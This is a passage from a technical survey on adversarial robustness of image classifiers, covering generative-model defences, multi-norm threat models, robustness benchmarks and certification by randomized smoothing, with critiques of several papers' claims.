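High realism is ahead in every row, but much of the lead may come from its higher clean accuracy. The bell-curve estimate used earlier for classifiers trained on generated images gives about 10% accuracy at low realism after 400 steps, assuming the attack lowers every margin by as much as it does at high realism. The measured value was 7.68%, so by this estimate realism itself would explain only a small part of the gap.

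Another pair of networks, HiFiC and Hyperprior, fits the argument better. HiFiC is the realistic version of Hyperprior. Its clean accuracy is lower (62% against 79%), but it was harder to fool in most of the tests with ten attack steps, with 11.83% accuracy against 0.98% under the best attack on each. Hyperprior's clean accuracy may be higher simply because it removes less from the image.

Gradient masking was extreme for Hyperprior. PGD with 400 steps left 78.92% accuracy at 4/255. When the researchers replaced the gradient through the network with random numbers, the attack did just as well, so the real gradient contained no useful information. They then trained a second network to imitate Hyperprior and used its gradients with BPDA, which reduced accuracy to 0.98%.

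For CRDR at high realism, by contrast, attacks using the real gradient worked better than those using this stand-in at 4/255 and 8/255, and accuracy fell to 1.30% at 16/255. This is decent evidence against simple gradient masking. However, most of the paper's comparisons use only ten attack steps. At 4/255, CRDR's accuracy was about 36% after ten steps, slightly higher than the 33.20% quoted for one adversarially trained classifier, but it was 17 points lower after 400 steps. Placing CRDR in front of eleven leading robust classifiers from RobustBench also lowered their accuracy, much as diffusion purification did in Lee and Kim's tests.

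Compression has the practical advantage of being easy to test. CRDR processes 100 images in 1.5 seconds, while Lee and Kim's improved purifier takes over an hour. The estimate for CRDR therefore uses ten times as many images as most estimates for DiffPure, and it had almost stopped falling after 400 steps.

### Classifying with the generative model itself

A generative model can also take the place of the classifier. A generative classifier estimates how probable the image x would be if its label were y, and picks the label that explains the image best. By Bayes' rule,

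p(y | x) = p(x | y) · p(y) / Σ p(x | y′) · p(y′),

where the sum runs over all labels y′. Suppose the log-likelihood of an image is −2,000 under the model for cats and −2,003 under the model for dogs. If both labels are equally common, the probability of "cat" is 1/(1 + e⁻³), or 95%.

Small perturbations can change likelihoods enormously, as Pope and colleagues showed with their frog example, so an image that still looks like a cat can end up with a higher likelihood under the dog model than under the cat model. Suppose the cat model's log-likelihood starts 3 higher than the dog model's. If a perturbation lowered the cat model's by 490 and the dog model's by 480, the dog model's would then be 7 higher.

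Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018) reported in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* that classifiers built from VAEs resisted attacks better than ordinary networks. Their defence is one of the thirteen whose accuracy fell sharply under the attacks in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). It is the randomised classifier described earlier that sometimes mislabelled even unperturbed images.

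Diffusion models have revived the idea. A diffusion classifier adds noise to the image and asks the denoiser to predict that noise once for each possible label. It chooses the label with the smallest average error:

min over y of the average over t and η of ‖ η̂(xₜ, t, y) − η ‖².

A small error roughly corresponds to a high likelihood. With ten labels and 100 random draws of t and η, classifying one image takes 1,000 runs of the denoiser. This classifier is slow to attack, but attacking it is simpler than attacking DiffPure. Each term of the average uses the denoiser only once, so a tester can compute the gradients separately and add them up, without backpropagating through a long chain of denoising steps.

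Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023) built on this in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* and reported 75.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, two points above the leading adversarially trained classifier. Their method first adjusts the image to make it more probable under the diffusion model, then compares the labels. The adjustment is a loop like those in TARO and AAOpt, so an attack has to compute its gradient through that loop as well. The re-tests by Kassis and colleagues and Du and colleagues focused on purifiers, so the evidence for the 75.67% figure comes mainly from attacks that the developers ran themselves.

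## Does robustness to one kind of perturbation carry over to others?

Most reported accuracies for robust CIFAR-10 classifiers refer to ℓ∞ perturbations of at most 8/255. An attack may miss harmful perturbations that this threat model allows, but a better search can find them. The threat model may also exclude perturbations that a real attacker would use, and no search within it can find those. DiffPure, for example, kept about 40% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks but almost none against smooth perturbations with an LPIPS limit.

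Carlini and colleagues' argument for norm budgets applies only to models that fail within those budgets. A model that passes under one norm may still fail under another.

### Spread-out and concentrated changes

The table gives the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 sizes of two perturbations of a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values. The ℓ1 size is the sum of the absolute changes. The budgets in the last row come from *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019).

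| | ℓ∞ size | ℓ2 size | ℓ1 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 values change by 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.66 | 92 |
| 11 values change by 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.66 | 5.5 |
| Budget | 0.03 | 0.5 | 12 |

The two perturbations have the same Euclidean length, but the first fits only the ℓ∞ budget and the second only the ℓ1 budget. Suppose a tester could check every perturbation within the ℓ∞ budget and found that none changed the label. The tester would then know that the first perturbation doesn't change the label, but would not have tested the second, which alters as few as four pixels.

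### Average and worst-case scores

A tester who wants to cover several threat models can combine their sets of allowed perturbations, S₁ to Sₖ, into a union. Robust accuracy on the union is

R_union = (1/n) · Σᵢ min over δ in S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sₖ of C(xᵢ + δ),

where C is again 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. An image counts as correct only if no perturbation from any of the sets changes its label. The average score, by contrast, is the mean of the robust accuracies R₁ to Rₖ for the separate sets.

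Suppose a classifier withstands every ℓ∞ perturbation on images 1 to 60 of a 100-image test set, and every ℓ1 perturbation on images 41 to 100. Its accuracy is 60% in each norm and 60% on average. Its accuracy on the union, where the attacker can use either norm, is 20%, because it withstands both only on images 41 to 60. Some benchmarks use "worst case" to mean the lowest score on any single attack type, which would be 60% here.

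### When two kinds of robustness conflict

Tramèr and Boneh's *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves that robustness to perturbations in one norm can rule out robustness to perturbations in another. The proof uses artificial data with two labels, +1 and −1. Each example has one strong feature, which usually equals the label, and d weak features, each drawn from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and a small mean with the same sign as the label.

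An input might have one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, and 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.02 when the label is +1 and −0.02 when it is −1. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but when the label is +1, the sum of the weak features has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is correct about 98% of the time. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.04 can lower every weak feature by 0.04, which moves the mean of the sum from 200 to −200, but can barely change the strong feature. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can turn the strong feature from +1 to −1, but can move the sum by only 2.

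A classifier that relies on the strong feature therefore resists the ℓ∞ attacker but fails against the ℓ1 attacker, and the reverse is true of a classifier that relies on the sum. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier for these data can have an average error below one half across the two attackers, which is the error it would have if it always gave the same label. They caution that real data are far more complicated.

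On CIFAR-10 the conflict was much milder. The perturbation budgets were 4/255 in ℓ∞ and about 7.8 in ℓ1. A network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations scored 71.0% against them, but only 16.4% when either kind was allowed. A network trained against ℓ1 perturbations scored 53.1% when either was allowed, and training on the more harmful of the two for each image raised this to 61.1%. Without any conflict, one network could reach 66.2%, the lower of the two specialists' accuracies in their own norms. Training for both therefore lowered accuracy by about five points, with a sampling margin of about ±3 points from the 1,000 test images.

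Tramèr and Boneh also let the attacker mix two kinds of perturbation, using a share β of one budget and 1 − β of the other. Against a linear classifier, mixing two norms is no more effective than using the stronger one alone. If the full ℓ∞ budget lowers the score by a and the full ℓ1 budget lowers it by b, the mixture lowers it by at most βa + (1 − β)b, which never exceeds the larger of a and b. On CIFAR-10, this mixture lowered accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%. Mixing ℓ∞ changes with small rotations and shifts had a larger effect. For networks trained against both, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 65.7% when the attacker could choose either one to 56.0% when it could mix them. On MNIST, it fell from 83.8% to 62.6%. Testing against a union of threat models can therefore miss attacks that combine them.

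A weak attack can also make robustness appear to carry over. On MNIST, the ℓ∞-trained network learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold of about 0.3, the ℓ∞ budget. Most pixels in these images are black, with a value of 0, so a tiny change to one of them has no effect and its gradient is zero. An ℓ1 attacker can push a few pixels over the threshold, but PGD relies on gradients to find which ones to change. The network therefore looked robust to ℓ1 and ℓ2 perturbations under PGD, but gradient-free attacks broke it. Training against all three norms produced the same gradient masking, and that network's accuracy was only about 50% when the attacker could use any of the three.

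### Training against three norms at once

Tramèr and Boneh run a separate attack for each norm and train on the worst result ("max") or on all of them ("average"). Maini and colleagues combine the norms within a single attack, multi steepest descent. At each iteration, it tries one PGD step in each norm, projects each result back inside that norm's budget, and continues from the one with the highest loss. The attack can therefore start with an ℓ∞ step and continue with an ℓ1 step if that gives a higher loss.

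The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the three budgets listed earlier. The test used 1,000 images and both gradient-based and gradient-free attacks, most with ten restarts.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| ℓ2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| ℓ1 only | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Max | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
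| Average | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| Multi steepest descent | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

Robustness carried over from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 but hardly at all to ℓ1, partly because the ℓ1 budget allowed larger changes. An ℓ1 budget of 12 lets an attacker change twelve colour values by the full range, and that change has a Euclidean length of about 3.5, seven times the ℓ2 budget. A smaller ℓ1 budget would have made the ℓ∞-trained network look more robust.

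Multi steepest descent scored less than three points lower than ℓ∞ training alone in ℓ∞, and 37 points higher in ℓ1. Its advantage over average training depends on the measure. Its mean over the three norms is 55.1%, compared with 53.8% for average training, a difference that sampling could explain, but it leads by more than six points on the union.

The network trained only on ℓ1 perturbations was not robust even to ℓ1 perturbations. It resisted ℓ1 PGD reasonably well, but the gradient-free attacks reduced its accuracy to 7.9%. Tramèr and Boneh's ℓ1-trained network did far better, with a smaller perturbation budget and an ℓ1 attack, SLIDE, that changes many values per step.

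### Do ℓ1 attacks need large changes?

Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, fix the ℓ1 budget and cap the change to any single colour value. With a budget of 4 and no cap, an attacker can change four values by the full range. With a cap of 16/255, the attacker has to change at least 64 values to use the whole budget.

Ordinary classifiers were almost as easy to fool with the cap as without it. Against a CIFAR-10 network, the ℓ1 version of Auto-PGD succeeded on 96.0% of images without a cap and on 92.7% with a cap of 16/255. Across 18 combinations of attack and ordinary model, attacks with caps of at most 32/255 kept a median of 97% of their uncapped success rate.

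Training against ℓ∞ perturbations should mostly remove weaknesses to small changes spread over many pixels, so attacks on an ℓ∞-trained network should depend more on large changes to individual pixels. Auto-PGD behaved this way on an ℓ∞-trained transformer, losing more than 5% of its success on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet under every cap tested, even the loosest at 64/255. But SLIDE kept at least 95% of its success with a cap of 64/255 on CIFAR-10 and of only 4/255 on ImageNet. The SLIDE result is harder to interpret because adding the cap also changed how the attack projects its perturbations.

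In one of their results, Auto-PGD succeeded against an ordinary vision transformer on 63.5% of ImageNet images without a cap and on 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped attack failed to find harmful perturbations that existed for at least 15% of the images. A tester comparing norms with one run of one attack could easily mistake an error of this size for a difference in robustness.

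### Nine attack types at twenty strengths

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested 16 CIFAR-10 classifiers against nine attack types at 20 strengths each. Besides the three norms, the types include colour shifts, two attacks that move pixels around (StAdv and elastic), two that perturb an image's JPEG encoding, and perturbations with an LPIPS limit. To make the attacks comparable, they divide a classifier's accuracy under each attack by that of a small network trained against exactly that attack:

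score = 100 · average over attacks P of acc(P) / acc*(P).

For example, if a classifier scores 30% where the specialist scores 60%, its ratio is 50. The worst-case score is the lowest ratio across the 180 attacks.

The best average score was 67.76 and the best worst-case score was 3.30. Scores are percentages of a specialist's accuracy, which cannot exceed 100%, so a score of 3.30 means an accuracy of at most 3.3%, well below the 10% expected from guessing. All 16 classifiers therefore did worse than guessing against at least one attack. Attack strengths went up to an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, more than three times 8/255, and an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, five times the usual one. Dividing by the specialist's accuracy only partly adjusts for the stronger attacks, because the specialist was trained at the same strength.

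Different classifiers also came first on the worst-case and average scores. The classifier with the best worst-case score was trained on perturbations with an LPIPS limit and labelled only 72% of clean images correctly. The one with the best average score was trained against three norms with extra data and labelled 89% correctly. Attacks that move pixels were generally the hardest to resist. On elastic attacks, for example, the highest score was 38.48.

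### Attacks the defender has not seen

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, don't allow defenders to train on the test attacks. They built 19 attacks for ImageNet, each of which uses PGD to adjust the settings of a visual effect instead of the pixels. The snow attack, for example, changes the brightness of individual snowflakes. Their main score is the average accuracy under eight of the attacks. The table adds the results for two of these: JPEG, which perturbs the compressed image, and kaleidoscope, which overlays coloured polygons.

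| Model | Clean | ℓ∞, 4/255 | Average of eight | JPEG | Kaleidoscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ training | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 6.9% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 training | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 39.7% | 0.3% |
| ConvNeXt-base, ℓ∞ training | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% | 39.0% | 2.5% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% | 16.1% |
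| DINOv2, ordinary training | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.3% | 46.2% |

Adversarial training helped ResNet-50 against attacks it had never seen, but most of its ℓ∞ robustness did not carry over. Two of the larger models, ConvNeXt-base and ConvNeXt-V2-large, have similar averages but different weaknesses. ConvNeXt-base resists JPEG perturbations and fails against coloured polygons, while ConvNeXt-V2-large resists the polygons, fails against JPEG perturbations and has no ℓ∞ robustness. DINOv2 has the best average, but it differs from the others in size and training data as well as in training method. Elsewhere, the paper lists DINOv2's ℓ∞ accuracy as 27.7%, probably by mistake.

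An earlier version of the paper, by Kang, Sun and colleagues, measured how the strength of ℓ∞ training affects robustness to unseen attacks. They used 100 ImageNet classes and divided each accuracy by a specialist's, much as Dai and colleagues do. Ordinary training averaged 14.0 against six unseen attacks, and training with an ℓ∞ budget of 4 out of 255 raised this to 42.3. Increasing the budget from 4 to 32 lowered the average to 31.8, even though the ℓ∞ score rose from 72.1 to 88.1.

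The fall in clean accuracy from 83.9% to 70.8% between the two budgets could explain part of the decline, but it is not the main reason, because an ℓ2-trained network with only 68.3% clean accuracy scored 50.5 against the same six attacks. A network can apparently become too specialised to the norm used in its training.

### Do the gains from generated images carry over?

Dai and colleagues tested 16 classifiers, two of which were trained on generated images. These two share a design and a training method, but one was trained against ℓ2 attacks and the other against ℓ∞ attacks. The ℓ2 version had the second-highest average score, 65.44, ahead of the 63.54 scored by a network of the same design that was trained against all three norms without extra data. The ℓ∞ version came only seventh, although it had the highest score of all on elastic attacks.

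Dai and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison. They trained a small network, ResNet-18, with and without a million images from the diffusion model that Gowal and colleagues used, and repeated this for four kinds of adversarial training. The average score rose in all four. The worst-case score did not follow:

| Training | Average score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS limit | Higher | About the same |
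| ℓ∞ | Higher | About the same |
| ℓ2 | Higher | Lower |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | Higher | Higher |

For the network trained with an LPIPS limit, generated images improved the lowest ratio for attacks in all three norms, both JPEG attacks and LPIPS attacks. They did not improve it for elastic attacks, and they clearly worsened it for colour shifts and StAdv.

The gains therefore carry over to some perturbations not used in training, but not to others. The evidence is limited, though. The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 tests in this comparison used only ten steps of PGD, and there is no such breakdown for the ℓ∞-trained network, so it is unclear how much that network gained in ℓ1 or ℓ2. Nobody seems to have isolated the effect for the leading CIFAR-10 classifiers, which were trained on at least 50 million generated images.

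Other features of those classifiers, such as network size and training length, may not carry over either. In the same study, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally scored better than ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, and longer training raised the average score but not the worst-case score. But larger networks are more prone to overfit when data are scarce, so the ranking might change with millions of generated images.

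Two recent studies cover many more models, but neither describes any of them as trained on generated images. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) took 40 pretrained networks and trained them further against ℓ∞ perturbations of 4/255 on six datasets. It then tested them with AutoAttack's four attacks in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and with eleven common corruptions, such as blur and snow. Convolutional networks with supervised pretraining on large datasets often did best. All the networks were trained with the same ℓ∞ budget, so a classifier's robustness outside its training norm also depends on its architecture and pretraining.

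*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, against six categories of black-box attack. The attacks have no norm limit and include geometric masks, inserted objects, corruptions and artistic renditions. The attack success rate was 3.2 points lower for each tenfold increase in training data and 13.4 points lower for each tenfold increase in parameters. Models with more data also tended to be larger, so these figures don't separate the two effects. DINOv2 matched the robustness of models trained on about 155 times as many images, which suggests that the choice of images matters more than their number.

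Many of these tests use the same altered images for every model and do not search for the worst change. They are closer to tests of accidental damage than to PGD, so a model that does well on them could still fail against an attack that searches for one. In one experiment that bears on transfer, Zimmerli and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on images with geometric masks, and it became robust to masks of other shapes but not of other colours.

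### Which perturbations belong in the test?

No list of perturbations can be complete, so a model that withstands nine types of attack could still fail against a tenth. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that there are infinitely many ways to change a picture without changing the class a person would assign it. Tramèr and Boneh show, by mixing perturbations, that even a short list leaves out combinations of its own entries.

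The usual advice is to base the threat model on how people will use the classifier. Kaufmann and colleagues mention advertisers who change pixels in their ads to get past ad blockers trained on earlier ads. An advertiser can visibly change every pixel of the ad as long as people still find it appealing, so a test of an ad blocker should allow large changes within the ad, not just those within a budget of 8/255. An artist who wants to protect a painting has to keep the changes nearly invisible, so a small budget or an LPIPS limit makes more sense in that case.

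How a classifier will be used also determines which score matters. If fog and blur occur by accident, average accuracy weighted by how often each occurs predicts the error rate. If an attacker can choose between an ℓ∞ and an ℓ1 perturbation for each image, the score that matters is union accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under both. A classifier that fails almost every time against this attacker can still have a much higher average accuracy.

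This makes the list shorter and more relevant, but still incomplete, because attackers change their methods once a defence is in use. Kaufmann and colleagues keep some attack types out of training, which gives at least a rough estimate of how well a defence works against new attacks. Developers can tune on 11 of their 19 attacks, while the other 8 are used for the main score and are meant to stay unseen. Those 8 are now public too, so a developer could tune on them, and a high score would then no longer measure robustness to unseen attacks.

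## Can robustness be established without relying on attacks?

Every estimate so far depends on which attacks a tester tried. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated budget changes the prediction for a given image, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and for which the tester has such a proof. It cannot exceed robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack cannot fall below it:

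certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

### A bracket for one network

For one small five-layer network, RobustBench lists both a lower and an upper bound on robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The lower bound is the provable accuracy, 32.24%, and the upper bound is the accuracy under AutoAttack, 32.64%. At most 40 of the 10,000 test images are undecided, so no future attack can lower the AutoAttack figure by more than 0.4 points. The leaderboard gives no provable accuracy for the leading classifier, so its bounds are 0% and 73.71%. The leading classifier is very probably more robust than the small network, but nobody has proved it. The small network is also a poor classifier, with a clean accuracy of only 44.73%.

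For a linear classifier, one line of arithmetic is enough to certify robustness. An ℓ∞ attacker needs a budget of at least about 0.083 to change the three-pixel classifier's label, and the calculation that gave this figure certifies that no smaller budget is enough.

For a deep network, a common method computes, layer by layer, a range that each internal value must stay within. These ranges are often too wide. Suppose a network copies a pixel x = 0.5 into two internal values u and v, and its score is u − v + 0.1. The score is always 0.1 because u = v. But with ε = 0.1, the method computes a separate range of 0.4 to 0.6 for each value and ignores that they are equal. Its lower bound on the score is therefore −0.1, and it issues no certificate. So a missing certificate doesn't prove that an image is vulnerable.

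Exact methods avoid this problem, but *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) noted that none had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations. The paper instead used randomized smoothing, which works with a network of any size.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns a classifier f into a new one, g. To classify an image x, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of x, runs f on each copy, and returns the most common label. If the most common label has a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up has p_B, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

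R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

can change the answer. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. In practice, testers assume that all the other votes went to the runner-up, which simplifies the formula to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

Suppose σ = 0.25 and "cat" gets 90% of the votes. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so R is 0.32.

The proof asks how much damage a shift of the image could do to the vote. Among all classifiers that give "cat" 90% on the noisy copies of x, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation δ. After the shift, its share of votes for "cat" is

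Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂ / σ ).

A perturbation of length 0.2 can therefore reduce the share from 90% to 68% at worst, and one of length 0.32 can reduce it to 50%. The real network may lose far fewer votes, but the vote share alone cannot rule out the worst case. The calculation does not use the network's structure or gradients, so gradient masking cannot distort the result.

Nobody can compute the true vote share of a neural network, so testers estimate it from a sample and use a cautious lower bound. If 90 of 100 noisy copies get the label "cat", the bound at 99.9% confidence gives a radius of only about 0.19. If 90,000 of 100,000 copies do, the radius is almost the full 0.32. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies, which took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image. Each image's certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

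The number of copies also limits the certified radius, which is only about 3.8σ even if all 100,000 copies get the same label. A larger radius requires more noise, which makes the images harder to classify. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, using a classifier with 67% clean accuracy. At a radius of 3.0, they certified 12%, and clean accuracy fell to 44%.

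### Diffusion models as denoisers and classifiers

An ordinary classifier does badly on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noise. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, instead put a diffusion model in front of an existing classifier. They look up the step of the forward process whose noise matches σ,

σ² = (1 − ᾱₜ) / ᾱₜ,

then rescale the noisy copy and run the denoiser once. The denoiser and classifier together play the role of f, so the certificate applies without any new proof.

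DiffPure, which provides no certificate of robustness, runs the whole reverse process. Carlini and colleagues use a single denoising step, which gives a blurrier but usually more faithful picture, because the full process adds fresh noise at every step and may add details that belong to another class. Without retraining the diffusion model or the classifier, they certified 71.1% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 57% for the best earlier method. At a radius of 3.0 they certified 13.1%, below the earlier best of 23.4%, and they suspect this is because the diffusion model adds false content when the noise is very strong.

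Certification requires considerable computation. Their system processes 825 noisy CIFAR-10 copies per second, so 100,000 copies take about two minutes. Certifying the full test set at one noise level would take one processor two weeks.

Diffusion classifiers, which choose the label that best helps the model predict the noise, can also be certified. *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) first proves a limit on how fast such a classifier's output can change. The resulting certificate needs no voting, but its radius can never exceed 0.39, and the average was 0.156. The paper then adapts the classifier to noisy images and applies randomized smoothing, which gave much larger radii. Classifying 10,000 noisy copies at 1,000 noise levels for each of ten labels requires 100 million runs of the network per image, although the paper says a billion.

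Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) returned to the one-step denoiser in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. They search for noise that the denoiser handles badly and train the classifier on the resulting images. The search resembles PGD, but a weak search could only make the classifier worse, not invalidate the certificate, because the certificate depends only on the votes.

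The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at four ℓ2 radii. Each value is for the noise level that works best at that radius, so a row can combine results from several classifiers.

| Method | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing alone (2019) | 61.0% | 43.0% | 32.0% | 22.0% |
| Diffusion denoiser, fine-tuned classifier (2022) | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |
| Diffusion classifier (2024) | 82.2% | 70.7% | 54.5% | 38.2% |
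| Diffusion denoiser, classifier trained on difficult noise (2025) | 69.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 46.6% |

The last two rows are each based on about 500 test images, so their margins of error are about ±4 points. The 2025 method's lead at a radius of 1.0 is large enough to be convincing, and so is the diffusion classifier's lead over that method at a radius of 0.25.

On ImageNet, Hedayatnia and colleagues report 74% at a radius of 0.5 and 29% at 3.0. They also ran the earlier method with a fine-tuned classifier and got 68% and 22%, but they tested only 100 images, so the differences are six and seven images. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) certifies a denoising process that takes many steps and adapts to the input, and it also reports better clean and certified accuracy on ImageNet.

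### How much do these certificates cover?

An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 is small for a large photograph. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over all the colour values of a 224-by-224-pixel image, changes each by about a third of the smallest step an 8-bit image can store.

The certificates also provide little evidence of robustness at the usual ℓ∞ budgets. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 can have a Euclidean length of up to 1.74, so a smoothing certificate would need at least that radius to cover every such perturbation. At 4/255 on ImageNet, the required radius is about 6.1. The certified accuracies above stop at radii of 1.0 and 3.0, so they cannot confirm the 75.67% robust accuracy reported for an earlier diffusion classifier at 8/255.

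This is partly a limit of Gaussian noise. Cohen and colleagues proved that the vote shares alone cannot certify anything beyond the ℓ2 ball of radius R. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), researchers have therefore tried other kinds of noise to certify regions of other shapes.

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier g. An operator who certifies g but runs f once on each image to save time has no guarantee. In practice, g also declines to answer when the vote is too close, so an attacker who cannot change the label may still be able to make g abstain by bringing the vote near 50%.

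Two papers from 2026 try to reduce the computation by changing what is guaranteed or how it is guaranteed. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces the large vote with a quick check and uses sample images to set the check's threshold. On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, full smoothing used 2,000 network runs per image and certified 70% of the images. The quick check needed 51 runs, 50 of them to choose the label, and approved 56%. It guarantees that, on average over many inputs, an attacker can change the prediction and still pass the check at most 5% of the time. That may be enough for someone filtering millions of images, but it doesn't prove that the prediction for any particular image is robust.

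*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports nearly ten times faster certification and much higher certified accuracies. At an ℓ1 radius of 3.0 on CIFAR-10, for example, it reports 76.1%, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method. It achieves this by treating the network as linear near each image. Real networks are not linear, so these figures are proven for the actual classifier only if the method also accounts for the approximation error.

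### Certifying a model that has no labels

A variational autoencoder doesn't predict a label, so Barrett and colleagues certify its r-robustness, meaning that when the input is perturbed, the reconstruction more likely than not moves by no more than r. Their certificate depends on how much the encoder and decoder can magnify the distance between two inputs.

A simplified version shows the idea. Suppose the encoder adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation s to each of d latent coordinates. Before this noise, it magnifies distances by at most a factor b, and the decoder magnifies them by at most a. The average squared distance between the two reconstructions is then at most a²(b²‖δ‖² + 2ds²). By Markov's inequality, the probability that they are more than r apart is at most

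a² · ( b²‖δ‖² + 2ds² ) / r².

The VAE is r-robust to δ if this is below one half. With d = 10, s = 0.1, r = 4 and a = b = 1, it is r-robust to every perturbation shorter than about 2.8. If both networks can triple distances, the guarantee covers only perturbations shorter than about 0.28. Barrett and colleagues therefore limit how much the networks can magnify distances during training, which lets a developer choose the level of robustness in advance.

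How much such a certificate means depends on r. A 4 and a 9 can be close in pixel distance, so the reconstruction might change from one to the other without moving further than r. A VAE that turned every input into the same grey blur would also have a perfect certificate, so the certificate has to be read together with the quality of the reconstructions.

Condessa and Kolter certify a different quantity, a minimum for the likelihood that a VAE assigns to a perturbed image.

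### GREAT Score

Generative models can also supply the test images. Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, propose to measure a classifier's robustness by averaging a quantity over images from a generator G. For an image of class c, the quantity is

g = √(π/2) · max( f_c − highest f_k among the other classes, 0 ),

where f_k is the probability that the classifier assigns to class k. If the right class gets 0.7 and the next one 0.2, g is about 0.63. An image that the classifier gets wrong counts as 0. The score needs one run of the classifier per image and no gradients. On CIFAR-10 it took at most 0.04 seconds per image, while AutoAttack took between 4 and 61 seconds.

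Li and colleagues present the average as a certified lower bound on the mean ℓ2 perturbation needed to change the label. The three-pixel classifier is a counterexample. For the image (0.5, 0.4, 0.7), it gives "cat" a probability of 62% and "dog" 38%, so g is 0.31, but a perturbation of length 0.5/√14, or about 0.13, reaches the boundary. A generator that produced only images very close to this one would have an average of about 0.31, more than twice the true mean perturbation.

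The error is in a step of the proof that uses a limit on how fast a function can change once it has been averaged over Gaussian noise in its input. In GREAT Score, the random numbers go into the generator, but the attacker perturbs the finished image, and nothing smooths the classifier there. For an ordinary classifier, GREAT Score therefore measures confidence but does not certify robustness. Li and colleagues did find that the scores of 20 generated images were smaller than the perturbations found by an attack, but this may be because the classifier was adversarially trained, which tends to make a network's output change slowly.

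The statistical guarantee concerns a separate matter, how close the average over n images is to the average over everything the generator can produce. The two differ by at most ε with probability 1 − δ (here a small probability, not a perturbation) if

n ≥ 32e · ln(2/δ) / ε².

With the 500 images used in the experiments and 95% confidence, ε is 0.80, which is useless for scores that ranged from 0.11 to 0.58. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result for averages of bounded quantities, gives a much tighter bound of ±0.08. The sample is therefore large enough to distinguish high scores from low ones, but not scores that are close together.

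The score's ranking of classifiers agrees moderately well with rankings based on attacks. Over 17 CIFAR-10 classifiers, its rank correlation with RobustBench's ℓ2 results was 0.66, where 1 means the same order. Rescaling the classifiers' outputs raised this to 0.90, but Li and colleagues chose the scale that best matched the results of an attack, so the higher figure depends on that attack. Rescaling also raised one classifier's score from 0.51 to 1.22, even though its predictions, and therefore its robustness, stayed the same.

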